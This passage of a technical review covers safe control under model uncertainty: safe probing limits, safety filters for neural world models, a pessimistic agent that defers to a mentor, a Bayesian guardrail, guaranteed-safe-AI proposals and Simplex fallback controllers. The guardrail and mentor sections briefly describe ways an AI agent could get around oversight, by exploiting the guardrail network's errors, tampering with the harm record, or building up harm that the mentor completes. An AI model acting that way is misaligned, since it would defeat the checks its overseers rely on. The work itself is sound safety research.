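All these methods assume that the controller can collect useful data while keeping a safe way out under every surviving model. Saligrama gives conditions under which no probing strategy can collect enough data.

Saligrama defines a commitment as the first action after which no safe continuation exists under some alternative model. A driver who enters a bend at a speed that is safe only on dry tarmac has committed to the road being dry. The observation this action produces comes too late to justify it. Precommitment information is the maximum expected evidence, in nats, that any safe controller can collect before it commits.

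The main example is a device that may be worn. At each step the controller chooses a command u between 0 and 1 and earns a reward of u. If the device is worn, the command also uses up thermal headroom:

d(t+1) = d(t) − θ·u(t)²

The headroom d starts at 4 and must not fall below 0. The wear rate θ is 0 if the device is healthy and 1 if it is worn. The controller cannot measure the headroom and gets only a reading of θ·u plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1.

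Until the controller knows that the device is healthy, the squares of its commands must add up to at most 4. A command u yields u²/2 nats of evidence on average, so the controller can expect at most 2 nats before it commits. Four commands at full power yield as much evidence as 1,000 small ones with the same sum of squares, so probing for longer does not raise this limit.

The amount of evidence the controller needs depends on the risk the designer accepts. Saligrama allows a probability of harm of 1/T² over T steps, which is one in a million for 1,000 steps. To reach that level, the controller can wait until the readings are a million times more likely for a healthy device than for a worn one, which takes about 13.8 nats of evidence. Longer runs require more evidence, but the available evidence stays at 2 nats.

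A controller that never commits does best by using the same command at every step. With u = 0.063, it earns about 63 over 1,000 steps, while a controller that knew the device was healthy would earn 1,000.

Saligrama's theorem sets a minimum loss when evidence is limited. With 2 nats of evidence and a risk of one in a million, no safe controller can commit on a healthy device with a probability above about 0.18. It therefore loses at least about 770 on average compared with a controller that knows the device is healthy. For Gaussian readings, a direct calculation gives a stricter limit: the best possible test would clear a healthy device only about 3 times in 1,000, so the loss is about 930. The impossibility depends on how little risk the designer tolerates, because accepting a 5 per cent risk of harming a worn device would let the designer clear a healthy one 64 per cent of the time with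 the same 2 nats.

Whether a controller can probe safely also depends on the noise. Suppose the sensor noise is uniform between −1 and 1 and the controller knows this bound. At each step, a healthy device then has probability u/2 of giving a reading that a worn one could not, which rules out the worn model. With u = 0.063, this takes about 32 steps on average. If the designer had cautiously assumed a noise bound of 2 instead, no command up to 1 could ever rule out the worn model. With the bound of 1, small commands work well because the chance of a decisive reading is proportional to u, while the wear is proportional to u². With Gaussian noise, the evidence is also proportional to u², so small commands have no advantage.

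Saligrama proves a similar result for a linear system with a quadratic cost, in which the controller knows that one of two input channels drains a hidden safety margin but does not know which. There too, the loss grows in proportion to time under any safe controller.

### When safe learning works

Changing the device or the sensor can remove the obstacle. If the headroom recovers by 0.05 per step, the controller can keep testing within the recovered margin, and the expected evidence reaches 13.8 nats after about 470 steps. A sensor that measures headroom directly also works. The controller issues commands that would use up one unit of a worn device's headroom, then stops. The two models then predict headroom levels that differ by 1, and each further reading adds half a nat at no risk, so about 28 readings are enough.

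Safe learning also works when the safe action is itself informative and the controller can repeat it. Saligrama's example is a vehicle that repeatedly drives towards a wall from a distance D and has to stop in time. Its braking strength θ is constant but known only to lie between 0.5 and 1.5. The reward is the entry speed v, and full braking stops the vehicle within v²/(2θ). The controller keeps a confidence sequence for θ and uses its lower end ϑ to set the speed:

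v = √(2Dϑ)

The vehicle stops in time whenever ϑ is at most θ. Each stop gives a new reading of θ, and the vehicle returns to the start with its safety margin intact.

With D = 1 and a true θ of 1, the best safe speed is 1.41. A controller that never learns always drives at 1.0, so it loses 0.41 on every run. With sensor noise of 0.3 and the confidence level that Saligrama uses, the learning controller typically reaches about 1.27 after 100 runs and 1.37 after 1,000. Its total loss grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of runs. In 20,000 simulated sequences of 5,000 runs each, it never hit the wall.

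A certainty-equivalent controller is unsafe here because its estimate is too high half the time, and whenever it is too high the vehicle can't stop before the wall. More data make the overshoot smaller but no less frequent. The probability that the controller hits the wall at least once by the eleventh run is 82 per cent.

Saligrama's proof that safe learning works needs four conditions:

- The unknown parameter stays constant.
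- Every experiment is safe and returns the system to a state from which the next one is safe.
- The evidence keeps accumulating.
- The performance loss shrinks as the estimate improves.

The scalar system with unknown a resembles the vehicle more than the worn device. Under u = −1.6x, the state stays in its tube indefinitely while disturbances keep moving it, so the controller keeps getting data about a without using up any margin.

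The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and the proof covers only a single parameter for which lower values are always the cautious choice. A controller can also fail despite having plenty of precommitment information. Different safe policies may be informative about different alternatives, with no single policy able to rule out all of them, or the controller may know the right model but have no safe path to the better way of operating. The general answer is unknown for systems where the evidence keeps growing, but more slowly than linearly with time.

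## Can this be done with learned neural world models?

The controllers described so far start from an equation with a few unknown numbers, or from a short list of models. Many robots instead use a neural world model trained on camera images and recorded actions. An encoder network compresses the images into a latent state, a list of numbers with no fixed physical meaning. Another network predicts the next latent state from the current one and the chosen action.

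Nobody can compute the exact consistent set for a learned neural world model. In the scalar system, each reading gives two linear inequalities on a. But a neural network can have millions of weights, its predictions are not linear in them, and there is no known bound on the disturbance to a latent state.

The exact set of networks that fit the data might not be much use anyway. A reading at x = 2 limits the parameter a, and therefore the prediction at every other x. But a large network can fit that reading and still predict almost anything at x = −2. The set would then include some networks that predict a crash after every action, so no action would be acceptable under all of them.

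Relying on the single best-trained network is risky because a planner searches for the action with the best predicted outcome, and often finds one whose outcome the network predicts too optimistically. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) review 163 works in *Towards Safe World Models* and warn that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety. They point out that some models predict only what matters for the reward, so the planner can fail to distinguish two situations that differ in a hazard. In *ICAT*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested video models on cases built from real incident reports and safety manuals, and found that the models often downplay or omit the severe outcomes of hazardous actions.

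### When every network in an ensemble is wrong

A common stand-in for the consistent set is an ensemble of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The planner treats an outcome as uncertain where the networks' predictions disagree. An ensemble resembles the finite lists of models discussed earlier, but there is usually no reason to think any of its members is right.

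The ensemble members share their training data and usually their design, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Their disagreement also depends only on the current state and the proposed action. Suppose five networks learn the scalar system from data recorded with a = 0.5. At x = 2 with no input, they all predict a next state of about 1, and they still do after a jumps to 2. Their disagreement stays near zero after the model fails because the calculation doesn't use the reading of 3.4.

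Disagreement is more useful as a sign that a state is unfamiliar. UNISafe, the system in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters* (2025), treats states with too much disagreement as unsafe and steers a robot arm away from them. But a model can also be wrong about familiar states or about objects it has lost track of. *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* describes a simulated car that avoided no obstacles unless it received their exact coordinates while driving. Ensemble disagreement was higher in a situation with an obstacle than in one without only 52 per cent of the time, which is about chance.

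### Measuring the model's error directly

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, compare each prediction with what the robot then observes. Their method is a safety filter, which lets the robot's ordinary policy act unless the predicted next state looks too dangerous, and otherwise uses the action of a separate safety policy. The filter judges danger by a learned safety value. This estimates the smallest safety margin the robot would ever have if it acted as safely as possible from then on, and a value below zero means that failure is unavoidable. Because the filter learns this value from trajectories simulated by the world model, errors in the model can make it too high. At each step, the method does the following:

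1. Encode the new observation and measure the distance between the resulting latent state and the predicted one.
2. Add this error to the record of past errors and choose a radius that covers most of them.
3. Predict the next latent state under the ordinary policy's action and take the ball of that radius around it.
4. Search the ball for the point with the lowest safety value.
5. If that value is at or below a threshold, use the safety policy's action.

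The radius comes from adaptive conformal inference (Gibbs and Candès, 2021). The designer chooses a target miss rate, where a miss is a step at which the error exceeds the radius. With a target of 20 per cent, the radius starts at the 80th percentile of past errors. At the step size that Cao and Bansal use, each miss raises the percentile by 4 points and each hit lowers it by 1. Five misses in a row from the start raise it to 100, and the radius then jumps to a fixed cap.

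The cap keeps the search away from latent states that don't correspond to anything physical. To set it, the designer records the errors in calibration runs. In the simulated arm study, the cap was the error level that 95 per cent of calibration runs stayed below for at least 90 per cent of their steps. The filter starts at the cap because it has no record of errors yet.

Unlike the ball, which contains possible states, a consistent set contains possible models, and this matters when the dynamics have changed. Suppose a filter for the scalar system keeps the model a = 0.5 after the alarm and uses the error of 2.4 as its radius. At x = 3.4 it accepts the old baseline's input of −1.7, which takes the state past its limit if a is 2. The radius is too small there because it comes from an error at x = 2, and the same mistake about a shifts the prediction by 5.1 at x = 3.4. The consistent set avoids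 this because the alarm reading changes its predictions at every state.

### Tests on a simulated car and a robot arm

Cao and Bansal compared their filter with three others, all using the same type of world model. LatentSafe doesn't adapt. UNISafe relies on ensemble disagreement. ACoFi adjusts its threshold when the safety value conflicts with a second estimate of it, computed one step ahead.

In the car study, a simple simulated car had to avoid obstacles. The world model learned from 1,500 runs, none of which included the slippery zone that made the car travel 1.5 times as fast. In the run that Cao and Bansal analyse, all three baselines collided after entering the zone. The ensemble's disagreement hardly changed and stayed below UNISafe's threshold until the crash. ACoFi's signal stayed at zero for several steps because both of its estimates came from the same wrong model and agreed.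 The prediction error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the zone, and the new filter steered away in time. This run shows how the signals fail, but it doesn't measure how often they do.

In the arm study, a simulated robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The world model learned from 3,000 scripted runs, 1,286 of them failures. Cao and Bansal first tested the filters with the model's natural errors. They then made the errors worse by changing the model's time step or by feeding it observations that were two or four steps old.

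With natural errors, the new filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the others. With the added errors, it had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than LatentSafe and ACoFi. UNISafe had the fewest failures there, but it often left the task unfinished because it kept classifying states as unfamiliar and the arm stalled. The new filter also left more tasks unfinished than before, since the ordinary policy had never learned to resume after an interruption. This may be a reasonable tradeoff, because an unfinished task does much less harm than a broken vase.

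In the hardware tests, a robot arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed 20 recorded runs that had failed and 20 that had succeeded with each of the four filters under three conditions, for 480 runs in total. Under normal conditions, all four filters rescued a significant number of the failed runs. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, LatentSafe and ACoFi prevented few failures, while UNISafe and the new filter still prevented many. When the observations were ten steps old, the best baseline rescued only half as many runs as the new filter.

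With 20 replays per case, only large differences mean much. The robot also followed recorded actions until a filter intervened, so the tests could not show whether it would stall as it did in simulation. Searching for the worst point raised the new filter's computing time from about 18 to 40 milliseconds per step, which is still fast enough for a robot that acts 15 times a second.

### What the coverage theorem promises

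Let T be the number of steps, α the target miss rate and λ the step size. The theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − α_cal, the share of steps at which the error exceeds the radius is at most

α + α_traj + (max(α, 1 − α) + λ) / (λT)

Here α_traj is the share of steps in a calibration run that may exceed the cap, and α_cal is the share of calibration runs that may break this rule.

The first and last terms follow from how the percentile moves. Each miss raises it by λ(1 − α) and each hit lowers it by λα. It can never go more than λ beyond 0 or 100 per cent, because at the top the radius is unlimited and no miss can occur, while at the bottom every step counts as a miss. The number of misses can therefore exceed its target, αT, only by an amount that does not grow with T. This part of the argument holds for any sequence of errors, even one that an opponent chooses.

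In the arm simulation, α was 0.2, α_traj was 0.1 and λ was 0.05, so the bound on the share of steps with misses is 30 per cent plus 17/T, where T is the number of steps. For runs of up to 24 steps, the bound exceeds 100 per cent and is uninformative. For 100 steps, it is 47 per cent. On the real arm, where α_traj and α_cal were both 0.25, the bound for a ten-second run is 56 per cent and holds only with a probability of 75 per cent.

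None of this bounds the number of accidents, since one miss at the wrong moment can cause a crash. A step without a miss can also be unsafe, because the safety value comes from the doubtful model and may be too high throughout the ball. If the encoder ignores an obstacle, the measured error can be small even as the robot drives into it, because the predicted and observed latent states can still agree.

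The cap also assumes that the new run is statistically similar to the calibration runs. Cao and Bansal note that the filter's own interventions can break this assumption. A change in the world can break it too, and if the errors then exceed the cap at every step, the bound fails when the filter is most needed. Cao and Bansal describe their method as reactive and without formal safety guarantees.

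### An agent that plans for the worst credible model

Some researchers study what planning over many world models could guarantee in principle for more capable AI systems, setting aside how much computation it would take. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that gives a prior probability to every model in a countable class. The models can depend on the whole history, so the class can include a model in which the world changes at step 1,000. After each observation, the agent updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then selects models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until they cover a fraction β of the total probability, say 95 per cent, and follows the policy whose worst-case value across those models is highest.

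A planner that relies on pessimism alone falls into the same trap as in the choice between a risky and a safe action, and never collects the data it lacks. The agent therefore has a mentor, a person or a trusted policy, that can choose the action instead. The agent samples a world model and a model of the mentor according to their probabilities. It defers to the mentor if the mentor would do better in the sampled world than the agent's own worst case by a random margin, or if every option has a worst case of zero.

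Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. Their safety result concerns any event E that has never happened. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time is at most

(1 − β) / (c·w)

where w is the prior probability of the true model. The number c compares this with the prior probability of a copy of the true model, which is identical until E happens and gives no reward ever after. Since the two models make the same predictions until E happens, no data can change their relative weight. If β is high enough, the copy stays among the models that the agent considers, so every plan that causes E has a worst case of zero. The designer never has to describe E.

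The proof assumes that the class contains the true model and the copy, so E must be simple enough to recognise. It also assumes that real rewards never fall below some positive minimum. The agent is only as safe as its mentor, and the mentor may cause E.

The required pessimism can be extreme. If w is 0.001 and c is 0.01, the agent must consider all but a ten-millionth of the total probability to keep the risk below 1 per cent. Letting the mentor act first helps, because the data raise the weight of the true model. If w reaches 0.5, the agent can ignore up to 0.005 per cent of the probability. But the designer doesn't know c, which differs between events. Under a prior that favours simple models, c tends to be small for events that are complicated to describe, so a given β protects less against them. The result also covers beneficial events, so the agent will rarely be the first to do something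 new and good.

The agent can also contribute to an event without completing it. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin, and heads gives twice the reward of tails. The agent learns to choose heads more often. Let E be the moment an observer becomes 99 per cent certain that the coin is biased. Under the agent's policy, E is certain to happen, however high β is. The agent will probably not take the step that completes E, so the mentor usually takes it. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover harm that the agent builds up gradually and the mentor completes.

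Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the agent is computable in practice only for very simple model classes. Their performance results hold only in the limit, and no finite bound on regret is possible in general because some environments allow irreversible mistakes.

### Bounding the probability of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use similar mathematics for a guardrail that accepts or rejects one proposed action at a time. Each theory of the world gives a probability that the action causes harm. The guardrail keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all more probable ones. It then rejects the action if any theory it keeps predicts too high a risk. For example, suppose three theories remain:

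| Theory | Probability given the data | Predicted risk of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.1% |
| B | 0.09 | 2% |
| C | 0.01 | 60% |

The average risk is about 0.9 per cent. With α = 0.05 the guardrail keeps A and B and reports 2 per cent. With α = 0.004 it also keeps C and reports 60 per cent.

If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is in the set at every step, and the reported risk is never too low. This is because the chance that the true theory's probability ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ, by the same gambler's argument as for e-processes. If the prior is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, α must be below 0.005, so in the example only the setting that reports 60 per cent has the guarantee.

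Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated choice among ten actions. Each action gives a random reward, and a reward above a threshold causes an explosion that ends the run. The agent starts with 1,024 equally likely theories, so the guarantee holds only for α below about 0.001. The guardrail rejected almost every action when α was close to zero, but it rejected few when α was close to 1, and explosions were frequent. In between, it performed much like a simpler guardrail that uses the average risk. For large α, it overestimated the risk more often than the theory guarantees, but mainly for the less dangerous actions. It usually underestimated the risk of actions whose true risk was 50 per cent.

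The guarantee requires the true theory to have a positive prior probability. Bengio and colleagues list other open problems. Some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions, so the guardrail can remain too cautious. A neural network would have to estimate the probabilities, and an agent might learn to propose actions that exploit the network's errors.

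The record of harm can also fail. One theory may predict when harm occurs and another when the system records it, and the two agree as long as the recording works. If it breaks, the data will fit the theory about the record better, because the data consist of what the system recorded. With a small α, the guardrail can keep both theories and so can reject actions that would tamper with the record for the first time.

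### Proposals for guaranteed safety

Bengio and colleagues intend their bound for the framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, where a verifier checks an AI system against a safety specification and a world model. The framework ranks world models by how much safety they would provide:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, so the assumptions are implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
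| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, tested by whether it gives enough weight to models that people have proposed |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws |
| 5 | None, because the safety claim holds in every possible world |

The neural world models in Cao and Bansal's tests are at level 1. At level 5 there is no model for an observation to invalidate, but few useful claims hold in every possible world. In the scalar system, allowing any a from −2 to 2 already left no acceptable input at x = 3.4. The framework allows different levels within one system, such as strong models of the machinery and weaker ones of the people around it. For people, the suggested method is to list everything a person might do and prove safety for each possibility. This is the robust approach with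 human behaviour in place of the unknown parameter, and it can be just as conservative.

One objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that the model can include its own uncertainty, and that an AI system able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate models are possible. But such a model might exist only inside the AI system, in a form that no expert can audit. A stronger reply is that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Explicit assumptions can still be false, so the proposal also requires that people be able to audit or monitor the model at run time.

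The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on these ideas through its Safeguarded AI programme. The original plan, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), included run-time checks for differences between the model and the world, and a backup policy for cases where the main policy's safety check fails. The backup would perform less well but have stronger guarantees in a wider range of situations. This research belonged to a machine-learning part of the programme that ARIA later cancelled. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the leading AI models had improved faster than expected, and many of the capabilities this part was meant to develop would probably arrive without it. ARIA moved the £18 million to tools for mathematical modelling and verification.

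The current plan, from May 2026, keeps the monitor and the backup controller. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann describes run-time monitoring as checking whether observations are consistent with the mathematical model and reporting anomalies to people. For automated control, the main controller, the monitor and the backup controller would receive a joint certificate. Teams of people and AI systems would update the models as they learn more. The plan does not describe a controller that works out which models still fit the data and keeps acting on them, although its modelling language should be able to express uncertainty without probabilities, as a set of such models requires.

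## When is a fixed fallback controller the better choice?

The main controller, monitor and backup in the Safeguarded AI plan resemble the Simplex architecture, an older design for control software that Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller normally runs the system while a monitor checks its commands. When the monitor rejects a command, a simple controller that engineers have already verified takes over. As Crenshaw (2008) summarises it, the system keeps the safety of the simple controller and gains the features of the complex one.

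### How the Simplex architecture works

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have verified bubble sort, which is slow, but cannot verify a much faster program. They can still use the fast program if a small verified component restricts it to rearranging the list, checks that the result is in order, and sets a timer. If the fast program is late or wrong, bubble sort sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct, however bad the fast program is.

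A monitor often can't tell whether a control command is correct, but it can check whether the baseline could recover from the resulting state, and let the command through if so. The baseline's recoverable region is the set of states from which it can recover without breaking a limit. The Boeing 777, for example, has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one that uses control laws from the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. According to Sha, the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the secondary controller's stability envelope.

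A fixed fallback controller can act immediately after an alarm. In the standard layout in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), the fallback controller computes its command continuously, so the switch only has to select it. The fallback controller needs no optimisation that could run late or fail in an emergency. It also doesn't have to do the main controller's job. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) requires only that it can maintain or recover safety.

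Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* that the fallback controller often just stops the system. They ran a neural controller and a fallback in separate virtual machines on one chip, so that a crash, a late output or a cyberattack on the neural side would not disable the fallback. They tested this on a real rover and inverted pendulum. A rover can stop and wait, but a pendulum falls if its controller does nothing, so its fallback has to keep balancing it.

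### The condition on a fixed baseline

Working out whether a baseline controller can recover takes a model of the world, unlike checking that a list is in order. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes the original design, in which engineers derive the baseline from a linear model of the system and the architecture protects only against faults in the complex controller. An alarm casts doubt on that model, so the fixed baseline has to work under every model that could then be true.

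In the scalar system, the old baseline u = −0.5x fails this test, but the rule u = −1.25x, which is safe for every a from 0.5 to 2, passes. At x = 3.4, it gives an input of −4.25 and a next state between −1.2 and 3.6, without any new computation.

But the designer would have had to choose this rule before knowing which alarm would come, and no single gain works across the whole physical range of a. If the first reading had been −3 instead of 3.4, a would have to lie between −2 and −1, and the same rule would take the state from −3 to somewhere between 5.75 and 10.75.

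The monitor also needs a good enough model, because it must switch before the state leaves the recoverable region. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tested such a monitor on a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path. Their baseline was two versions of a path-following rule, chosen from 24. Computing the recoverable region took about 100 minutes per version on a laptop. On the robot, the monitor's decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, within a control period of 50 milliseconds.

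To provoke failures, they reversed the main controller's steering and varied how far ahead the monitor predicted. The table gives the largest distance from the path in metres:

| Monitor's look-ahead | Simulation with the equations used in the proof | Simulation with wheel slip | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step (0.05 s) | 0.98 | 3.3 | 11.4 |
| 10 steps (0.5 s) | not tested | 0.89 | 1.11 |
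| 15 steps (0.75 s) | not tested | 0.47 | 0.68 |

With a one-step look-ahead, all 4,000 runs of the first simulation stayed within the limit, as expected from the proof. The equations leave out wheel slip, actuator delays and limits on acceleration, and the same design failed badly on the real robot. Looking 15 steps ahead fixed this, but Jäger and colleagues found that number by experiment, so the proof does not cover it.

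### What dropping models gains

A safety rule that covers a wide set of models can be too cautious to be useful. *Reducing Conservatism in Model-Invariant Safety-Preserving Control of Propofol Anesthesia Using Falsification* (Yousefi, van Heusden and colleagues, 2018) simulates a machine that gives the anaesthetic propofol automatically. The main controller aims for a target depth of anaesthesia, and a safety system keeps blood pressure from falling by more than 50 per cent. The safety system has models of nine at-risk patients, but it is not known which one describes the patient being treated.

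In the first version, the safety system always acts on the worst of the nine predictions, so one very sensitive patient model restricts the drug for everyone. Blood pressure stayed within its limit in every case, but most patients never reached the required depth of anaesthesia. In the second version, the safety system drops a model when its prediction differs from the measured blood pressure by more than 17 per cent. All nine patients then reached the required depth, about as well as when the safety system knew each patient's own model. Dropping models loosened the restriction on the drug but left the blood pressure limit at 50 per cent. If the sensor fails, the safety system drops no models and the restriction stays in place.

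For each model, the safety system computes the set of states from which some infusion rate keeps the patient within the limits. It then requires the state to lie in the overlap of these sets. Yousefi and colleagues prove that a single infusion rate is then safe for all the models, assuming that the controller adjusts continuously and the drug acts in the same direction in every model. This guarantee does not hold for the scalar system, which acts in steps. At x = 3.4, every a from −2 to 2 has some acceptable input, but no single input is acceptable for all of them.

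Each simulated patient matched one of the nine models, and the 17 per cent threshold equalled the largest error in fitting the original patients, so the safety system could never drop the right model. The first few minutes of real clinical recordings were enough to rule out models that were far off, which supports part of the method.

Abdelsalam, Subramanian and colleagues measure the effect of updating the set in *Adaptive Tube-Enhanced Multi-Stage Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*. They simulated a chemical reactor in which one uncertain parameter sets how strongly a reaction speeds up with temperature. The controller plans for the parameter's lowest, middle and highest values at once. One version keeps the original range of 6 per cent either side of the nominal value, and the other narrows it during the first five steps (two and a half minutes).

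| True value relative to nominal | Range after five steps | Hourly profit, fixed range | Hourly profit, updated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 0.940 to 0.946 | $7,285 | $7,483 |
| 1.00 | 0.975 to 1.007 | $3,255 | $3,617 |
| 1.06 | 1.025 to 1.060 | $932 | $1,405 |

Over 500 simulations, the average profit rose from $3,561 to $3,982 an hour, or 12 per cent. The relative gain was largest where the reactor was least profitable. Both versions kept the temperature within its limits in every run. However, Abdelsalam and colleagues set the safety margins by extensive simulation and did not prove them sufficient.

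Both studies compare robust control with and without updates, but neither includes a fixed baseline or starts with an alarm. The true model is in the set from the beginning, so the studies measure the benefit of learning and provide little evidence about recovery from a model that has failed.

### Tests on real hardware

Most evidence for the set-based response comes from simulation, but there are recent flight tests with small quadrotors. In *Robust Adaptive Lyapunov-Based MPC for Nonlinear Systems with Experimental Validation* (2026), a custom-built quadrotor controlled its tilt and heading by replanning every 0.02 seconds. A similar controller that did not adapt had a large constant error. The test had no external disturbance, so it shows the benefit of adapting but doesn't test robustness to gusts.

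The controller in *Planning to Learn* (2026) computed each plan for a small Crazyflie quadrotor in about 8 milliseconds on a graphics processor. It limits how far its parameters can move at each update, instead of requiring each new parameter set to lie inside the last one. In a separate comparison, controllers with that requirement ended with smaller parameter sets but larger tubes around the position.

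*Robust H∞ Controller Design For INDI-Controlled Quadrotor Using Online Parameter Identification* (Aantjes, Blaha and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a robust controller's gains to parameters that the quadrotor identifies on board. Earlier work had shown that identification takes less than half a second, short enough to finish while a thrown quadrotor is still in the air. In flight tests, the identified parameters were far outside the range the controller was designed for, but the quadrotor still flew acceptably if its motors responded quickly enough. A robust design can therefore work outside its guaranteed range, but designers can't count on this in advance.

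None of these tests begins with a detected model failure. In a full test, the model would fail during operation, and the controller would rebuild the set of models that fit the data and continue under a new plan. Its performance would be compared with that of a fixed baseline.

### What the set-based response costs

Computing time is the most obvious drawback. The Crazyflie's 8 milliseconds are nearly 300 times the average decision time on the delivery robot, though the two systems do different jobs. *Robust adaptive tube tracking model predictive control for piece-wise constant reference signals* (Peschke and Görges, 2023) reports computing times of 40 milliseconds on average and 90 at most for a simulated work machine, such as a combine harvester. The updates let the machine run close to its engine's load limit, whereas a version without them stayed well below it. After an alarm, recomputing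 the gain and the tube can take far longer than an ordinary step, as it did in Buerger and Cannon's tests.

A wide set of surviving models can also leave the planner with no solution. In a quadrotor simulation in *Certainty-equivalent adaptive MPC for uncertain nonlinear systems* (2026), an earlier robust adaptive controller failed to find a plan at 6 per cent parameter uncertainty, while the study was concerned with uncertainty of over 50 per cent. The study's own controller acted on a single estimate and took 14 milliseconds per step. Acting on a single estimate avoids the problem of a wide set, but gives up the requirement that each plan be safe under all surviving models.

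Both responses depend on the disturbance bound, but a wrong bound can do more harm to the set-based one. If a is still 0.5 and a single disturbance of 2.4 caused the alarm, the consistent set contains only wrong values. The planner that minimises the worst case then applies −5.44 at x = 3.4, which can take the next state to −4.7 even if disturbances stay below 1 again. The fixed rule u = −1.25x applies −4.25 and puts the next state between −3.6 and −1.5. The rule ignores the data used to estimate a, so one misleading data point cannot change it, but it would fail if disturbances of 2.4 could keep occurring.

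### Using both

A fixed baseline can hold the system while the controller computes the set of models that still fit the data and a new plan. In the scalar system, u = −1.25x can hold the system indefinitely, and its first step from x = 3.4 also produces useful data about a.

The designer can prepare several baselines and use the consistent set to choose between them. A rule u = −kx keeps the state between −4 and 4 if a is within 0.75 of k. Six rules, with k from −1.25 to 1.25 in steps of 0.5, are enough to cover any range of a at most 1 wide. A transition from a state of size 2 or more always narrows a to such a range. After the alarm, the controller can then choose a suitable rule with only a few arithmetic operations, provided that the disturbance bound is right and a does not change again. Similarly, the delivery robot's monitor checks its baselines against only the path curvatures that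 could occur during the recovery, which gives a larger recoverable region than checking against all curvatures.

Other designs make the baseline adaptive. According to *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021), L1-Simplex uses a baseline that estimates and compensates for linear model errors, and RSimplex extends this to nonlinear ones. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance verification of the baseline with checks at run time, so the baseline can be a controller that is hard to verify, such as MPC for a group of robots. After an alarm, those checks would have to cover every model that still fits the data.

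A simpler mode can also be kept ready in case no robust plan exists, like the gatekeeper's backup trajectory during probing. Peschke and Görges add a "recovery mode" for when a model update leaves the planner without a solution. The controller keeps the previous estimate and steers towards zero until the updated problem has a solution, which they prove will happen in finite time. Their proof requires each new set to lie inside the last one. If an alarm empties the set, the guarantee no longer holds, and the system needs a baseline that was checked against a wider range of models.

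### Choosing a response

The choice depends partly on how soon the system could break a limit. At x = 3.4 with a = 2, it could do so after a single step without input, so a controller that needs several steps to plan must have a baseline controller ready.

The choice also depends on whether the system has a safe resting state and can reach it. The rover can stop, but the pendulum has no safe resting state. Stopping the infusion early avoids a further drop in blood pressure but leaves the patient without anaesthesia. Stopping must also work under every surviving model. The vehicle that drives towards a wall needs twice the available distance to stop if it enters at a speed of 1.41 and its brakes are as weak as the surviving models allow. A parked vehicle collects no data about its brakes, so someone has to test them before it drives again.

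| Time before a limit could break | Surviving models | Reachable safe resting state | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too short to plan | any | yes | stop |
| Too short to plan | one prepared baseline covers them | no | use that baseline, then plan with the set |
| Too short to plan | no prepared baseline covers them | no | no guarantee is possible |
| Long enough to plan | a robust plan exists | yes | plan with the set if stopping is costly, otherwise stop |
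| Long enough to plan | a robust plan exists | no | plan with the set |
| Long enough to plan | no robust plan exists | yes | stop |
| Long enough to plan | no robust plan exists | no | soften the limits or judge which models to drop |

Where no guarantee is possible, only preparation before the alarm could have helped, such as a reserved margin or more baselines.
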